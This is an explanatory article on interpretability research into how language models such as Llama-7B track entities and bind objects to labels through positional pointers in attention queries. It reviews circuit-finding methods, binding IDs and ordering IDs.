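# Positional pointer signals in attention queries: how language models track entities and bind variables

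## How one attention head can tell another where to look

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text from the words before it. To predict well, it has to distinguish the things the text mentions. After "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", for example, it should continue "Box F contains the" with "apple", not "computer". Researchers use the term entity tracking for the general skill of following people and objects, and what the text says about them, as the text goes on. Binding is the narrower skill of linking a thing to its property, such as an object to its box, when nothing in the text changes.

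One attention head can direct another through a positional pointer, a signal that marks an item's place in a list but holds none of the item's content. Some parts of the network compute which item a question concerns and write the signal for its place (the third, for instance) at the last word of the text. Later parts use the signal to find the item and copy it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) described such a pointer in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters.

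### What a single head does

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer adds its output to it. Layers receive information from earlier layers only through this stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

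Each layer has two parts. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes every token separately. Beside it work a number of attention heads, and these alone move information between tokens. At each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices and so obtains three vectors. The query, q, encodes what the reading token seeks. The key, k, is what a token offers for matching, and the value, v, is what the head copies from that token if the match succeeds. The head compares the query at the reading token with the key at every token it may read from, and converts the results into weights:

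weights = softmax(q·k/√d)

Here q·k is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the reading token. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the large scores of long vectors would leave almost no gradient through the softmax for training.

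Language models also set the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight is zero and information can flow only forward through the text.

### Passing on a place and passing on content

Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads, and values determine what it copies from there. All three come from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values.

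In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, which changes where the later head looks. In value composition, the later head copies onward what the earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads linked through values behave like a single "virtual" head, because two steps of moving information can be combined into one. Query composition does not reduce to a single head in this way, because it changes the attention pattern.

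Keys can also carry an earlier head's output, and the best-known case is the induction head. One head records at each token which token came before it. A later head then looks for a token whose predecessor matches the current one, and copies that token. If the text already contains "Nathan", this mechanism continues a second "N" with "athan". Because induction heads are good at repeating text, tests of subtler forms of retrieval have to be designed so that repetition does not solve them.

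### The box task

Much of the evidence on pointers comes from variants of a test that Kim and Schuster built for *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), after finding that an earlier result was weaker than it looked. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues had trained a classifier to predict the contents of seven beakers from a model's internal activations, and it was right about three-quarters of the time. But in 87.6% of the cases, the beaker either still held its original contents or had ended up empty. In the other 12.4%, which required tracking, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time.

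The replacement describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, followed by up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. The text breaks off after "Box N contains". Kim and Schuster chose boxes because word associations don't help predict what is in them (eggs often end up in bowls, but a brain is no more likely to be in Box 4 than in Box 2). They also left out any operation that empties a box, since a single word like "drain" would then reveal the answer. Of the models they prompted, only those in the GPT-3.5 series could track changes. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) has since found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and reports that large enough models are more accurate than people.

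To study the mechanism, Prakash and colleagues simplified the task by dropping the operations. They kept the seven boxes and gave each a random letter and one single-token object. When no operation affects the queried box, a model can answer by copying from the opening description, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats such cases as trivial for that reason. The simplified task still tests binding, which *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes as a prerequisite of entity tracking.

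The new version also reverses Kim and Schuster's word order, from "Box F contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box F". With the original wording, an induction head could find the earlier "Box F contains the" and repeat what came next. After the change, the question and the description no longer share that phrase.

The new order also explains why the last word needs a pointer. Information flows only forward, so the token "apple", which comes before the letter F, cannot hold any information about it. A query built from the letter alone would match the token "F" and miss the object. A query for objects in general would match all seven, and a head that spread its attention evenly over them would leave the model with a one-in-seven chance of guessing right.

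The network can retrieve "apple" in two ways. The token "F" in the description can read back to "apple" and store a copy, which later heads carry to the end of the text. This method would use only value composition. Alternatively, the network can determine that F belongs to the first clause, bring only that fact to the last token, and use it to build a query that retrieves "apple" from its original position. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B mainly uses the second method.

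### A toy calculation

Three objects are enough to show how the second route works. Suppose that the keys at "apple", "computer" and "document" hold the order codes e1, e2 and e3. These are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so the dot product of a code with itself is 1 and with any other code 0. Let the query at the last token be 4·e2, where the 4 already includes the division by √d. (In the original transformer, with d = 64, the undivided score would be 32.)

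The scaled scores are then 0, 4 and 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the second object receives 54.6/56.6 of the attention, or about 96%, and the head's output is very close to the value of "computer". If an earlier head writes e3 instead of e2, the query becomes 4·e3.

| Object | Order code in the key | Weight, query 4·e2 | Weight, query 4·e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | e1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
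| computer | e2 | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| document | e3 | 0.018 | 0.965 |

The answer changes from "computer" to "document" only because the query changed. The keys and values at the three objects stay the same, and no head carried the word "document" to the end of the text beforehand. Value composition could give the same answer if we left the query at 4·e2 and replaced the value at the second object with that of "document", so we can't distinguish the two cases from the output alone.

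The toy example also shows how a correct pointer can be too weak. With seven objects and the same query strength, the correct object gets 90% of the attention, and its score must rise to about 5.1 to bring that share back to 96%. Overlap between codes reduces the share more. If the dot product of neighbouring codes were 0.5 instead of 0, the scores for the three objects would be 2, 4 and 2, and the second object's share would fall to 79%.

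### What makes a signal a pointer

A model's output alone doesn't show whether a signal points to a place in the text or carries the content found there. A pointer is therefore defined by an experiment in which the signal from a run on one text is copied into a run on another. The signal is a pointer if the model then outputs whatever is at the marked place in the second text, and it carried content if the model outputs the answer from the first.

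Prakash and colleagues used pairs of short descriptions to test what information attention heads carry. In one text, a book is in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. In the other, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The researchers copied the output of selected heads from the first run into the second. If those heads carried the word itself, the model would answer "computer". If they carried the letter C, it would find no matching box. If they carried the box's position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the second text, and this was the main effect for two groups of heads in Llama-7B. "Cross" answers neither question, so it is hard to explain as a leftover from either run. To check for letters separately, the researchers made the first question about Box Y, which exists only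 in the second text, and looked for the answer "pot".

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. The right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the other. When they transplanted the pointer from the other story into the original, the model answered "beer", the drink at the marked place in the original story. It answered "tea" when they transplanted at the same token but in later layers, because by those layers the model had already fetched the content. They call the matching code stored at the earlier word the "address" and the content beside it the "payload".

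### The tools for testing such claims

These transplants are called interchange interventions, or activation patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs, replace chosen activations in one run with those from the other, and observe the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the method a formal basis by pairing the network with a hypothesised algorithm and making matching swaps in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

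Replacing a head's whole output affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether the head acts on a particular later head directly or through others. To address this, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which replaces the output only along the route to a chosen receiver, such as a later head's query, and recomputes the rest as usual. This makes it possible to distinguish query composition from value composition. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths and tested it on induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple account given above explained 28% of the heads' effect, and adding further routes from the tokens involved raised the figure only to 49%.

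Mean ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with that output's average over a set of reference texts. Wang and colleagues preferred this to setting the output to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. Averaging removes only what varies across the reference texts, so the position a pointer indicates must vary among them, or the ablation will leave part of the pointer intact.

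Ablation also lets researchers score a circuit, a subset of components thought to perform a task. The score, called faithfulness, is the circuit's performance when the outputs of all other components are replaced with their averages, divided by the full model's performance. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly and the circuit alone 60%, faithfulness is 0.75. For the box task, Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy over 500 examples and ablated only attention heads, leaving all MLPs in place. A high score therefore means that the chosen heads and the MLPs together are enough to recover most of the full model's accuracy, but it doesn't show what each head does.

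*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which stops a later token from reading from an earlier one in chosen layers. The method sets the attention score between the two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, usually across several neighbouring layers. If the probability of the right answer drops sharply, this shows that needed information passes between those tokens in those layers. Finding no drop is weaker evidence, because the information may already have moved to another token in earlier layers.

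Testing heads one at a time misses those that work only in combination. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with desiderata-based component masking. The researcher lists triples, each containing an original text, an alternate text and the output expected if the right components are swapped between them. The method then uses gradient descent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every component, with a penalty for swapping more components, and finally rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

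Davies and colleagues applied the method to short arithmetic problems with variables in Llama-13B, and it selected nine attention heads and one MLP out of 1,640 components. The results depend heavily on the choice of triples. The first requirement was that the answer should follow the variable's value when that value came from the alternate text. The second was that swapping addition for subtraction in the alternate text should not change the answer. A mask trained on both met the first in 84% of new cases and the second in 82%. A mask trained on the first alone scored 93% on the first and 11% on the second. It selected a cluster of MLPs in late layers, which probably write the finished result and have little to do with looking up the variable.

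## The entity-tracking circuit found in Llama-7B

Davies and colleagues picked out nine attention heads in Llama-13B, in layers 11 to 19 of 40. All nine act on the last token, because the search covered only what each component adds to the residual stream there. The heads seem to fetch a variable's value whatever arithmetic follows. Davies and colleagues trained their mask only on addition and subtraction. When they tried it on multiplication, swapping the ten selected components made the answer follow the other text's variable in 84% of cases, compared with 11% when they swapped nothing. When one text used addition and the other multiplication, the same swap left the original answer in place 91% of the time. The model seems to retrieve the value and then compute with it. But an experiment confined to the last token can't show how the heads find the right value earlier in the text.

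Three of the same researchers helped answer that question for the box task in February 2024. Prakash and colleagues traced the route through Llama-7B from the box named in the question back to the object, and found four groups of attention heads operating at three different tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* later reported the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B.

### One prompt through the circuit

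In one example prompt, a magnet is in Box O, a bell in Box M, a leaf in Box W, a cup in Box G, ice in Box J, milk in Box Z and a wire in Box H. The prompt ends with "Box W contains the", so the right next word is "leaf", the third of the seven objects. The letter W occurs once in the description and once in the question, and the circuit uses both occurrences.

The route starts at the W in the description, where the Structure Reader heads (group D) read mainly from the clause containing it, "the leaf is in Box W", and add the result to the residual stream at that letter. At the W in the question, the Position Detector heads (group C) attend to the earlier W and copy information from it, including group D's output, so the two groups are linked by value composition.

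The Position Transmitter heads (group B) work at the last word, "the". They attend to the W in the question and bring forward what group C wrote there, which is value composition again. The Value Fetcher heads (group A) also work at the last word, mostly in later layers. The final link is query composition: group B's output changes the Value Fetchers' queries so that they attend to "leaf" and copy it, which raises the word's score in the model's output.

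| Group | Works at | Attends mainly to | Output affects | Heads | Layers (of 0–31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, Structure Readers | W in the description | words of the same clause | values of group C | 5 | 8–12 |
| C, Position Detectors | W in the question | W in the description | values of group B | 20 | 1–13 |
| B, Position Transmitters | final "the" | W in the question | queries of group A | 7 | 11–19 |
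| A, Value Fetchers | final "the" | "leaf" | the model's answer | 40 | 14–29 |

The circuit therefore performs two lookups. The first uses the letter W in the question to find the position of the W in the description, presumably by matching the two tokens. The second uses that position to find an object.

Attention knockout supports this route without relying on a selection of heads. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from one token to another in every layer, then removed the block one layer at a time to see when accuracy recovered. Accuracy depended on the last token attending to the letter in the question in early layers and to the correct object in later layers. It also depended on the letter in the question attending to the earlier mention of the same letter. Blocking a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy.

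The last token has to read from the object itself, which is the most informative of these results. If later heads had relied on a copy of "leaf" stored at the W in the description, blocking the last token from reading "leaf" would have done little harm.

### How the researchers found the heads

The search ran backwards from the answer. Prakash and colleagues took 300 prompts and paired each with a noise prompt that had random objects, letters and question. They then patched one path at a time with activations from the noise prompt and computed

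score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org

Here p_org is the probability of the right word in the normal run and p_patch is its probability after the patch. If a patch lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The researchers formed group A from the heads with the most negative scores on the direct path to the output. They then formed group B from the heads with the strongest direct effect on group A, and repeated the step to find groups C and D.

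The score ranks heads but doesn't set a cut-off. Prakash and colleagues first kept 90 heads (50 in group A, 10 in B, 25 in C and 5 in D) and then pruned them. To test each head, they first removed up to 30% of the others in its group, choosing those whose absence made that head matter most. Otherwise, a useful head could have looked unnecessary because another did the same job. They then removed the head itself and measured how much more accuracy the circuit lost. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

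Each of these 72 is a pair of a head and a token, so the same head can be counted more than once. Head 23 of layer 11 belongs to groups B, C and D, and three other heads belong to two groups each, so the circuit uses 67 of the model's 1,024 heads. In the slides of their conference talk, Prakash and colleagues count 55,296 head-and-token pairs in the whole model, of which the circuit contains about 0.13%.

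When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output, the circuit answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly. The full model also scored 66%, so faithfulness was 1.00. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token scored close to zero. They probably fell below the guessing rate because a model with nearly all its heads replaced by averages rarely names one of the seven objects.

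A faithfulness of 1.00 shows only that the circuit and the full model have the same average accuracy. If each is right on 66% of prompts, both could be right on as few as 32%. The score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices in such a test, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at all tokens or only some. Published circuits have been tested with different choices, so their scores are hard to compare.

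Prakash and colleagues also tested the circuit's completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared their accuracy. If the circuit contained every head involved in the task, the two accuracies would match.

| Group removed | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A, Value Fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 |
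| B, Position Transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| C, Position Detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D, Structure Readers | 0.58 | 0.46 |

When group A or group B is removed, the full model keeps some accuracy and the circuit keeps almost none. Prakash and colleagues conclude that heads outside the circuit take part in the task. Some of these may be backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones are missing. But guessing may explain part of the gap. An accuracy of 19% is not far from the 14% that a model would reach by naming one of the seven objects at random, and the reduced circuit may no longer reliably name any of them.

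### Object, label or position

Path patching established which heads matter and how they connect. To find out what information these heads carry, Prakash and colleagues transplanted their outputs from one text into another, as in the example with the book, the cup and the computer in Boxes A, B and C. The second text has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. Without a transplant, the right answer is "document". The three tests differ in the question that ends the first text, and in each test a specific answer would indicate what the heads carry.

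| Test | Question in the first text | Telltale answer in the second text | What the heads would then carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Box B contains the" | cup | the object itself |
| Label | "Box Y contains the" | pot | the letter in the question |
| Position | "Box C contains the" | cross | the place of the right object |

In the object test, "cup" doesn't appear in the second text, so the model can only have gotten it from the transplant. In the label test, the first text has no Box Y, so the letter is the only useful information the heads could carry over. If the answer stays "document" in every test, the transplanted heads carry none of the three, or too little to change the answer.

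Heads in the same group may have different functions, so the researchers used the masking method of Davies and colleagues to choose which heads to swap. For each group they trained three masks, one per test, on 1,000 examples. They then measured the effect of the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this ten times with fresh samples.

The mask selected all 40 heads of group A for the object test. For the position test, it selected 5 of the 7 heads in group B (71%) and 14 of the 20 in group C (70%). No test had much effect on group D. Prakash and colleagues named groups A, B and C based on these results. They later ran the same tests on three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and found that the groups had the same roles.

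The figures of 71% and 70% are shares of heads, not of cases in which the model answered "cross". The function of the remaining two heads in group B and six in group C is unknown.

The label test is the least reliable of the three. The question in its first text is about a box that the description never mentions, so the Position Detectors find no earlier Y to read from. A head that passes on a letter only after finding a match would have nothing to pass on, and the test would miss it. The position test partly makes up for this, because its first question is about a box that the description mentions.

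### How well the names fit the heads

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested each of the 40 heads in group A, the "Value Fetchers", after the output of two automated systems for interpreting model components conflicted with the published description. Over 500 prompts, only 12 heads gave the right object their strongest attention in more than half of cases, although the group's name suggests that all of them find it. The rate was 90% for the best head and 2% for the worst.

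They also used the logit lens, which translates each head's output directly into word predictions. For five heads, the top word was a wrong object from the prompt more than half of the time. Some of these misses may come from prompts that Llama-7B itself gets wrong, but not all of them can if the model answers about two-thirds of such prompts correctly.

These results are compatible with the object test, which swapped all the selected heads at once. A head that spreads its attention over several objects still writes the names of objects, and together with 39 others it can help replace one answer with another. The poorly fitting heads also seem to do little damage. When Haklay and colleagues replaced a single head's output with its output on another prompt, the right word became at least 1% more likely in only 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the head. Still, far fewer than 40 heads find the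 right object.

The division into groups is better supported. Haklay and colleagues measured how alike any two heads are by swapping their weights and checking how much the model's predictions changed. The change should be small if the heads do the same job. They then computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. The published groups scored 0.17, and random groups of heads scored −0.24.

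Group D is the weakest part of the account. Its heads are called "Structure Readers" only because of where they attend, and in their slides Prakash and colleagues call the group's function a "mystery". If the heads wrote the position of their clause, copying their output from a third clause into a first one should have produced the third object, but it didn't. Removing the heads from the full model lowers accuracy only from 66% to 58%.

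The order of the layers also limits what group D can contribute. A head receives input only from earlier layers, and the earliest Structure Readers are in layer 8. Eight of the twenty Position Detectors are in layers 1 to 8, so they can't be using group D's output. They must get their information from something else at the earlier letter, such as MLPs or heads outside the circuit.

### Does Llama-7B track position?

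Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model primarily uses positional information to track the objects. For groups B and C, the position test rules out the two obvious alternatives, that the heads carry the object's name or the letter of its box. Path patching also shows that group B acts on the queries of group A, as expected of a pointer.

In eleven further tests, the researchers varied the wording of the first text and transplanted only the position-carrying heads of group B. The model named the object at the marked position in only 16% to 38% of cases, even when the change was as slight as leaving out the commas. Heads that the researchers left alone may still have carried the original position, and the model's own errors limit how high the rate could go. Even so, a signal that decides the answer in well under half of cases is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

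The model's accuracy limits the claim too. Suppose Llama-7B either finds the right object or guesses evenly among the seven. If it finds the object in a share s of cases, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/7, so an accuracy of 0.66 means it finds the object in about 60% of cases. The failures could come from a pointer to the wrong place, from a pointer too weak to single out one object, or from Value Fetchers that read from several objects at once. The search for the circuit can't distinguish these causes, because its only criterion was whether a head raises the probability of the right answer.

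A larger gap is that Prakash and colleagues left the MLPs running and did not analyse them. The model has to compute each clause's position in the list, but heads that attend only within a clause can't determine this from its words, because "the leaf is in Box W" reads the same whether it comes third or sixth. The MLPs or heads outside the circuit may do part of this counting.

The object raises a similar problem. A query can single out "leaf" only if its key differs from those of the other six objects in a way the query can detect, yet the circuit contains no head that works at the object tokens. The ablation may have missed such heads. All the prompts follow one template, so the third object is always at the same token position. If the researchers averaged each head's output separately at each position, the average would still contain whatever marks the object as third.

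The fixed template also makes "position" ambiguous. In every prompt of this form, the third object is the sixteenth token, counting commas, and belongs to the third box. The basic position test gives the same result whether the pointer encodes the object's place among the objects, its token position, or its box's place among the boxes.

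## What the pointer encodes: order in the text or a label for each pair

When the model answers "leaf" to a question about Box W, the pointer could encode a token position, the pair's rank in the list, or a label for the pair. A fixed template can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have changed the text around the list or altered the vectors that the model stores while reading it.

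Token place counts every token from the start of the text. Rank counts only items of one kind, so "leaf" stays third however many other words come before it. An ordering ID encodes rank. A binding ID is a tag, which is a mark that "leaf" and "W" share and the other entity groups lack. The tag needs no numerical meaning, as long as each group has a different one.

| What the pointer encodes | Filler words before the list | A further clause before the list | Two stored items trade places |
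|---|---|---|---|
| Token place | code changes | code changes | answers switch |
| Rank | code stays the same | code goes up by one | answers stay the same |
| Tag | code stays the same | depends on how the model assigns tags | answers stay the same |

The last column assumes that the model writes the rank into an item's vector when it first reads the item. Moving the vector then changes the item's apparent position but not the code stored in the vector. So neither adding filler nor moving vectors can distinguish a rank from a tag, and a test that does so needs a text in which the order of the items and their grouping disagree.

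### Early tests with extra text

Prakash and colleagues used the eleven variants of their transplant test to try to narrow down what "position" means. Nine of these show what does and doesn't disturb the pointer.

| Change to the first text | Model names the expected object |
|---|---|
| No commas between clauses | 38% |
| Extra words between object and box | 38% |
| A preface before the list | 35% |
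| A remark after the list | 34% |
| A further clause at the end | 31% |
| A further clause at the start | 25% |
| Three boxes without contents named before the right clause | 20% |
| "is not in" for "is in" | 18% |
| Box named before its object | 16% |

The preface ("There are a bunch of boxes containing objects") is the best test of whether the pointer encodes token position. If each word is one token, the preface and its comma add nine tokens, which moves the third object from the sixteenth token to the twenty-fifth. In the second text, which has no preface, the twenty-fifth token is in the fourth clause. A pointer to a token position should have led the model to that clause, but the model named the third object almost as often as it did when only the commas were missing. The count therefore seems to start at the beginning of the list rather than the beginning of the text.

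The expected answer was based on a count that left out the extra clause at the start. In the example, the question concerned the fifth of eight objects, and the expected answer was the fourth of seven. A pointer based on a count of every clause would lead to the fifth, so the drop to 25% suggests that the count often includes the extra clause.

Rank can't explain the bottom rows of the table, because writing "is not in" halves the rate without changing the order of the objects. Prakash and colleagues speculated that the model counts the links between boxes and objects from the start and also tracks what each link means. They left a full description of the encoding to later work.

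### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) worked out the tag reading in detail in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then has to name Bob's city. To do this, it must connect Bob with Thailand and recall that the capital is Bangkok. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-7B.

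The proposal is that the model adds two vectors at each name and each country, one for the content and one for the pair:

name: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) encode the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and b_E(k) and b_A(k) encode the binding ID of pair k, counting from 0. Names and countries have different vectors for the same ID, which need not be similar as long as the model can match them. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that it does this by comparing the vectors in attention heads.

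They first checked whether each token holds its own share of the information. They replaced the activations at a country in one text with those at the country in the corresponding pair of another text, while holding the activations at all later words of the description fixed. The model then connected the original name with the new country. When they also replaced the activations at the name, the model connected the new name with the new country, and when asked about the old name, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the answers.

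A binding ID never appears without some content, so no one can read it off directly. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two IDs instead. They took the activations at the second country in many texts, subtracted those at the first country in other texts, and averaged over 500 samples. The countries vary at random, so their content cancels out, which leaves

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

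Adding Δ_A(1) to "France" should turn f_A(France) + b_A(0) into f_A(France) + b_A(1), and subtracting it from "Thailand" should do the reverse. The model would then pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, although the text is unchanged. Swapping the IDs of the two names should have the same effect, and swapping those of both the names and the countries should restore the original pairs.

| IDs swapped | Question about first name | Question about second name | Same swaps with random vectors |
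|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

These accuracies are measured against the original text and count only the two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 0.50. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The double swap is the strongest evidence for the additive form because it brought accuracy back to 97% or more. A second intervention would have lowered accuracy further if the added vectors had merely damaged the representations. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

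Feng and Steinhardt tested whether binding depends on token position in LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia models, which use rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and leave the residual stream unchanged. Changing the angle therefore makes a stored item appear at a different position without altering its content. Moving the two names until they had swapped positions made almost no difference. Moving the countries made whichever one appeared later slightly more likely, regardless of which name the question mentioned, whereas the effect of a change in binding would depend on the name. The accuracies in the table correct for this bias by subtracting each answer's median log probability.

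A pointer that depends on where an item currently appears would have failed this test. But the moved vectors still contain whatever the model stored in them when it first processed the text, and the model could have computed that code from the token's original position. Only changing the text itself can rule this out.

The IDs also lie in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the ID difference between two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new vectors made from mixtures of ID differences. Accuracy recovered when the two new IDs were far enough apart but stayed low when they were close. Mixtures with negative coefficients also worked, even though they lie outside the range of the original IDs.

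Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used binding IDs, and the swaps worked better in larger models. IDs estimated on one task often worked on another. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, they erased the IDs from the capitals task and added back differences between IDs estimated on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the capitals task itself, 0.80 with those from sentences about favourite fruits, 0.71 from coloured shapes, and 0.47 from short biographies, where the attribute is a whole sentence.

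One of the source tasks lists all names before all countries: Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand "respectively". IDs taken from this task restored accuracy to 0.87. A name and its country are in different parts of the sentence, so they can't get the same ID from sharing a clause, but they do have the same rank in their own lists.

Feng and Steinhardt found that Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, did not use binding IDs when a multiple-choice prompt listed its lettered options before the question. Copying the activations at the end of the option "Negative" and at the space after it from one prompt to another was almost enough to switch the letters, although these tokens were the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter directly with the option.

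### Ordering IDs

The swaps above changed the stored names and countries. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) instead intervened at the box letter in the question, which is where the Position Detectors in the Llama-7B circuit write the pointer.

They ran Llama2-7B, the successor to Llama-7B, on 1,000 prompts with seven boxes each and collected the activation at the queried letter. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 8, the first direction ordered the letters by their box's place in the list, from first to seventh. The letters varied at random, so the direction can't encode which letter was queried.

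To find out whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues asked about the first box and moved the activation along it in equal steps:

x* = x + α·Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation, B projects it into the subspace of the leading directions, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole change. The second direction keeps a fixed value. One step should make the model name the second object, two steps the third, and so on.

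In one prompt, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one to six steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The answers follow the order of the list, but "map" appears twice and "coat" is missing. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the code being continuous. Each rank occupies a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size may stay within one stretch or skip the next.

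On average, each object's score rose most at about the number of steps that matched its rank. The pattern held in five other sets of sentences, about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things, and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The subspace therefore explains the overall trend in the answers but not every answer. The researchers started only from the first item and tuned the step size, so the results don't show that the model itself reaches later ranks in equal steps.

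Tests with extra text separate an entity's rank from its token position, which the experiments with moved vectors left unresolved. When Dai and colleagues put phrases of different lengths before the list, the value along the order direction correlated strongly with rank and almost not at all with phrase length. In another dataset, they repeated a fixed clause until queried entities of different rank were at the same token position, and they still found the order direction.

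The most direct test inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. After one step along the direction, the model still named the second object about as reliably as before. If the step had moved the pointer to a later token position, the pointer would have landed on an "ah" instead. The model therefore neither uses this code as a token position at lookup nor computes it from token position.

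### From a list to a grid

A list of boxes gives each entity one property, but a person in a story may have a birthplace, a home, a favourite city and a city they dislike. An ordering ID for the person alone would not distinguish these four. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (April 2026). They generated 1,000 stories in each of five domains and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short narratives. Each story had three entities and four relations, giving twelve attributes.

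Partial least squares, which looks for directions that best predict given numbers, can recover two indices from the activation at each attribute in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B: the entity's place in the order of introduction and the relation's. Two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. In a plot of the two strongest directions, the attributes form a grid, with entities along one axis, relations along the other, and a separate cell for each combination.

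The researchers tested the model with analogies because an induction head could answer direct questions by matching the wording. For example, if Sean goes with Perm, where he now lives, what goes with Jose? The model has to take the relation from the example and the entity from the name. To map the cells, the researchers sampled 10,000 points on the plane and shifted the activations of attributes from 50 stories toward them. An attribute scored highest in its own cell, and its score fell smoothly as its activation moved away.

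The pointer in these texts seems to have two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Shifting the name in the question by one entity index lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the next entity's attribute for the same relation. Shifting the example by one relation index, or the last token by either index, had the corresponding effect. Stronger disturbances along the plane reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random directions had little effect.

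Dai and colleagues also tested whether the activations encode the distances between indices or only their order. They replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100, which made the prediction only slightly worse. They conclude that the activations preserve order but not distance. However, all these sequences increase, and a method that can combine several directions might also fit a scrambled sequence. The regular steps from one cell to the next are better evidence of order.

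The grid encodes more than order. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, have similar codes even though they appear at different points in the text. This fits the early finding that a "not" in the clause disturbs the pointer.

### Codes for the previous entity

Rank and tag both give each token a single group. In *Slot Machines* (April 2026), Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether one token can carry information about two groups. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each character had one of 15 traits. They tried to recover the traits of all the characters described so far from the activation at the end of each sentence, in layer 45 of 64.

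The probe consists of several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that determines which slots to use at a given token. The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model stores "this character is tall" and "the previous character was tall" in different directions.

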